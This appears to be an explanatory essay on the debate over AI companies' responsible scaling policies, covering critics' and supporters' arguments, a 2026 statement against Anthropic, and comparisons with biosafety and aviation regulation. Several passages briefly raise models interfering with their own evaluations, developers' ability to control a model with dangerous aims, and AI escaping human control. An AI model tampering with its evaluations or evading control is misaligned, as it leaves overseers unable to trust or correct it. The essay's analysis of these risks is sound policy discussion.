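In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), a debate with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong objected to the policies' name because it implies that a company can scale responsibly and will normally keep scaling. A reader of Hubinger's essay made the same point by comparing it to "responsible fishing policy", which suggests that fishing will continue.

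Habryka proposed replacing the name "responsible scaling policy" with "conditional pause commitments." Companies would say what would make them stop and what would let them resume, and outsiders could criticize both. Greenblatt agreed that the new name was better, even though it left out the safeguards. He wasn't sure names mattered much. Christiano also conceded that the original name might be wrong. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose other names for their frameworks.

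Habryka had other complaints that a new name would not resolve. METR had defined a policy as specifying what a developer can handle safely, and he objected that a developer can only specify what it *thinks* it can handle. Greenblatt agreed that the definition should say "claims". The correction matters because permission then depends on the developer's belief, which may be wrong and which the developer profits from holding.

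Greenblatt thought researchers could write reasonably good tests for when a model becomes dangerous. Habryka was more worried about the tests a company must pass to continue, which would have to withstand "billions to trillions of dollars of economic pressure". Greenblatt agreed that these tests were very tricky. The pressure has since reached the top of Habryka's range. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

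Greenblatt later became more cynical, writing that companies probably wouldn't pause alone and that he didn't expect them to commit to specific tests that were hard to cheat. He suggested they could instead promise to let a third party examine the evidence, including internal knowledge, and publicly state how high the risk was. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic come fairly close to this, but Anthropic does not have to wait for one before releasing a model.

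### Calls for a halt

In a 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his coauthor Gabe accused many supporters of responsible scaling policies of dishonesty. They said that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would stop all progress toward AI with general, human-level abilities, but in public mostly praised the policies. As a result, they argued, politicians and others heard that there was an acceptable way to continue, and saw those who wanted a stop as a minority. Leahy and Gabe said people were using the policies to "safety-wash" scaling.

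A reader replied that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they are open about preferring $20, as Karnofsky was when he said publicly that he would prefer a pause. This is a good answer to the charge of lying but a weaker one to the charge of displacement, because if most people who want $20 campaign for $15, legislators may conclude that hardly anyone wants more than $15.

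Habryka thinks something like this happened. In the 2026 comments, he estimated that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into plans based on conditional commitments and the tests they needed. Another commenter thought he was overstating it. A defender of the policies replied that governments had shown almost no interest in slowing AI down immediately, so a campaign for a halt would have done even worse. Nobody can check what would have happened if the same people had spent those years asking for a halt.

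Karnofsky had considered this danger in 2023 and thought it worth accepting. He expected governments to treat company policies as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong. Even if support was weak, he thought the world would at least have industry standards that included conditional pauses. Support turned out to be weak, and Anthropic has since dropped its general commitment to pause, so that benefit is much smaller than he expected.

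### Dangers that the tests miss

Hubinger thought careful researchers could reliably test whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried. Nobody knew how to test whether it would try, so he wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for later research to fill.

One reader thought even a complete set of tests would be insufficient, because people only write tests for problems they have thought of. The reader wanted companies to pause unless they could show there were no other catastrophic problems. Another participant in the debate replied that governments won't act on the mere possibility of unknown dangers. Hubinger hoped that a deep enough understanding of models would reveal such dangers. Greenblatt worried less about unknown dangers than about models that might interfere with their own evaluations.

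The case of Claude Mythos Preview gives the objection some support, because Anthropic's policy did not cover hacking. But Anthropic withheld the model anyway, so a gap in the policy does not always lead to a dangerous release.

The second kind of test also remains a problem. When METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk was low, it relied mainly on what Anthropic's models could not do. According to Hubinger, developers can justify only early models this way.

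### People who never agreed

Karnofsky's compromise was meant for people who disagreed about AI, but most of those who bear the risk took no part in it. If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic, for example, most of the victims would have had no say in the model's release. In 2023, one reader objected to calling it a compromise at all, writing that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take. Karnofsky replied that he had counted compromise as a point in the policies' favor, not as proof that they were right.

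A more general reply is that no society asks everyone to consent to every risk. Planes fly over people who never fly, but an elected government decides how safe the planes must be, and voters can replace it. This argument works well when a public authority grants the permission, but poorly when a company gives itself permission. Christiano largely accepted the point, writing that the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer.

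It isn't clear what the public would choose. A commenter on *We're Not Ready* said that surveys showed considerable support for a strictly enforced global pause. Another doubted that people would still support a pause if it meant dismantling much of the chip industry.

Companies can also reply that a release adds little marginal risk when competitors have similar models, but nobody consented to the competitors' risk either.

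### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures six days later, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

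According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), one of the organizers' charges is that Anthropic "quietly" dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length. A stronger version of the complaint is that the company kept a reputation it had earned partly through a promise it no longer makes.

The statement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not what policy they would prefer instead. Its signatories include Leahy and the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some, such as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, also have their own business interests. These people are very unlikely to agree on a condition for releasing a model.

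Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to show that it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Both statements could be true, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still more dangerous if it is ahead of them.

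### Laboratories and airliners

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for laboratories that handle germs. Aviation is also comparable, because a manufacturer has to meet safety conditions before it can sell a new airliner. The table describes the American systems.

| | Laboratories | Airliners | AI company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | Usually the institution's biosafety committee, and a federal program as well for the most dangerous germs | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The developer |
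| Who carries the burden of proof | The researchers, who assess the risk and show that their precautions fit it | The manufacturer, which shows that its design meets published standards | The developer's staff, who have to convince its leaders |
| How permission ends | The committee stops the work, or the federal program suspends the laboratory's registration | The FAA grounds the planes or suspends the design's certificate | The developer withdraws the model, or a government intervenes |

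Laboratories, like AI companies, do much of their own oversight. But rules tied to federal research funding have long required many biosafety committees to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. This partly answers the objection about consent. A federal agency can also stop the work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in 2019 when it halted research on dangerous germs at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems decontaminating wastewater.

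Biosafety levels are a good analogy for protecting AI models from theft, since both aim to contain something dangerous, but a poor one for releasing them. A laboratory with the highest biosafety level may keep the Ebola virus, but it may not distribute it to the public. Anthropic could reply that its classifiers block dangerous knowledge while leaving useful abilities available. That makes a released model more like a vaccine made from a dangerous virus, and a company needs a regulator's approval to sell a vaccine.

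Aviation regulators require a manufacturer to show that any failure likely to destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which by convention means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Anthropic's older policy also put the burden of proof on the developer, but an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator outside the company.

Outside approval does not guarantee safety. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking, and Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX, later than many other countries did, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing made changes. The system failed to prevent the crashes, but afterward Boeing could not decide for itself when the planes were safe to fly again.

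Defenders of company policies can point out that aviation standards developed over decades, and that a regulator could not have written them for the first planes. This is a fair argument for starting with rough rules. It is less convincing for the worst dangers of AI, because aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and an AI catastrophe may do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

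### What each side would accept

Supporters have attached their own conditions. In 2023, Hubinger wanted reliable capability tests, evidence (perhaps from an outside auditor) that companies were not rigging them, and laws that would eventually bind every developer. Karnofsky wanted a global pause to last until it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk. He now accepts much less from a company acting alone, if its policy makes the company safer than it would otherwise be.

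Some critics would accept a stricter version of the exchange. The reader who worried about untested dangers wanted companies to say openly that a pause might last for years, and to set very cautious requirements that they could relax only after an outside review. That reader also wanted each company to list what it would do alone separately from what it would do if others joined it. Anthropic began separating the two in 2026, but did not adopt the cautious requirements.

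Habryka's main condition is that a company must not be able to rewrite its commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. On timing, at least, he is closer to the supporters of conditional pauses than his criticism suggests. He does not think a short pause in the last few years would have been useful in itself, and in the 2026 comments he said his ideal point for halting would have been roughly the level of ability he expected AI to reach in early 2027.

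Leahy and Gabe would not accept any company policy as a substitute for stopping. They wanted companies, funders and researchers to say publicly that progress should stop, and then to work together toward a world where humanity's existence is not at risk.

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on strangers in return for benefits, and how much it matters that a company keeps its word. But the two sides also disagree about facts:

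- **How much risk the policies remove.** Christiano thought very good ones might cut it tenfold. Greenblatt thought fivefold was more realistic, and that the risk was higher to begin with.
- **Whether developers can control a model that has dangerous aims.** Greenblatt saw about a 70 percent chance that developers of early transformative AI could make good arguments that they had it under control. He thought this would cut the risk by a factor of three to five and make the models perhaps half as useful. Habryka expected it to be much harder.
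- **Whether governments would have supported a halt.** Habryka thinks political support in early 2026 was about what he had expected in 2023, or slightly higher. Supporters of the policies had hoped for much more, and took the shortfall as evidence against campaigning for an immediate pause.
- **What a pause by one company would achieve.** Some critics hope it would alert the public and governments. Karnofsky expects that most people would see it as crying wolf.
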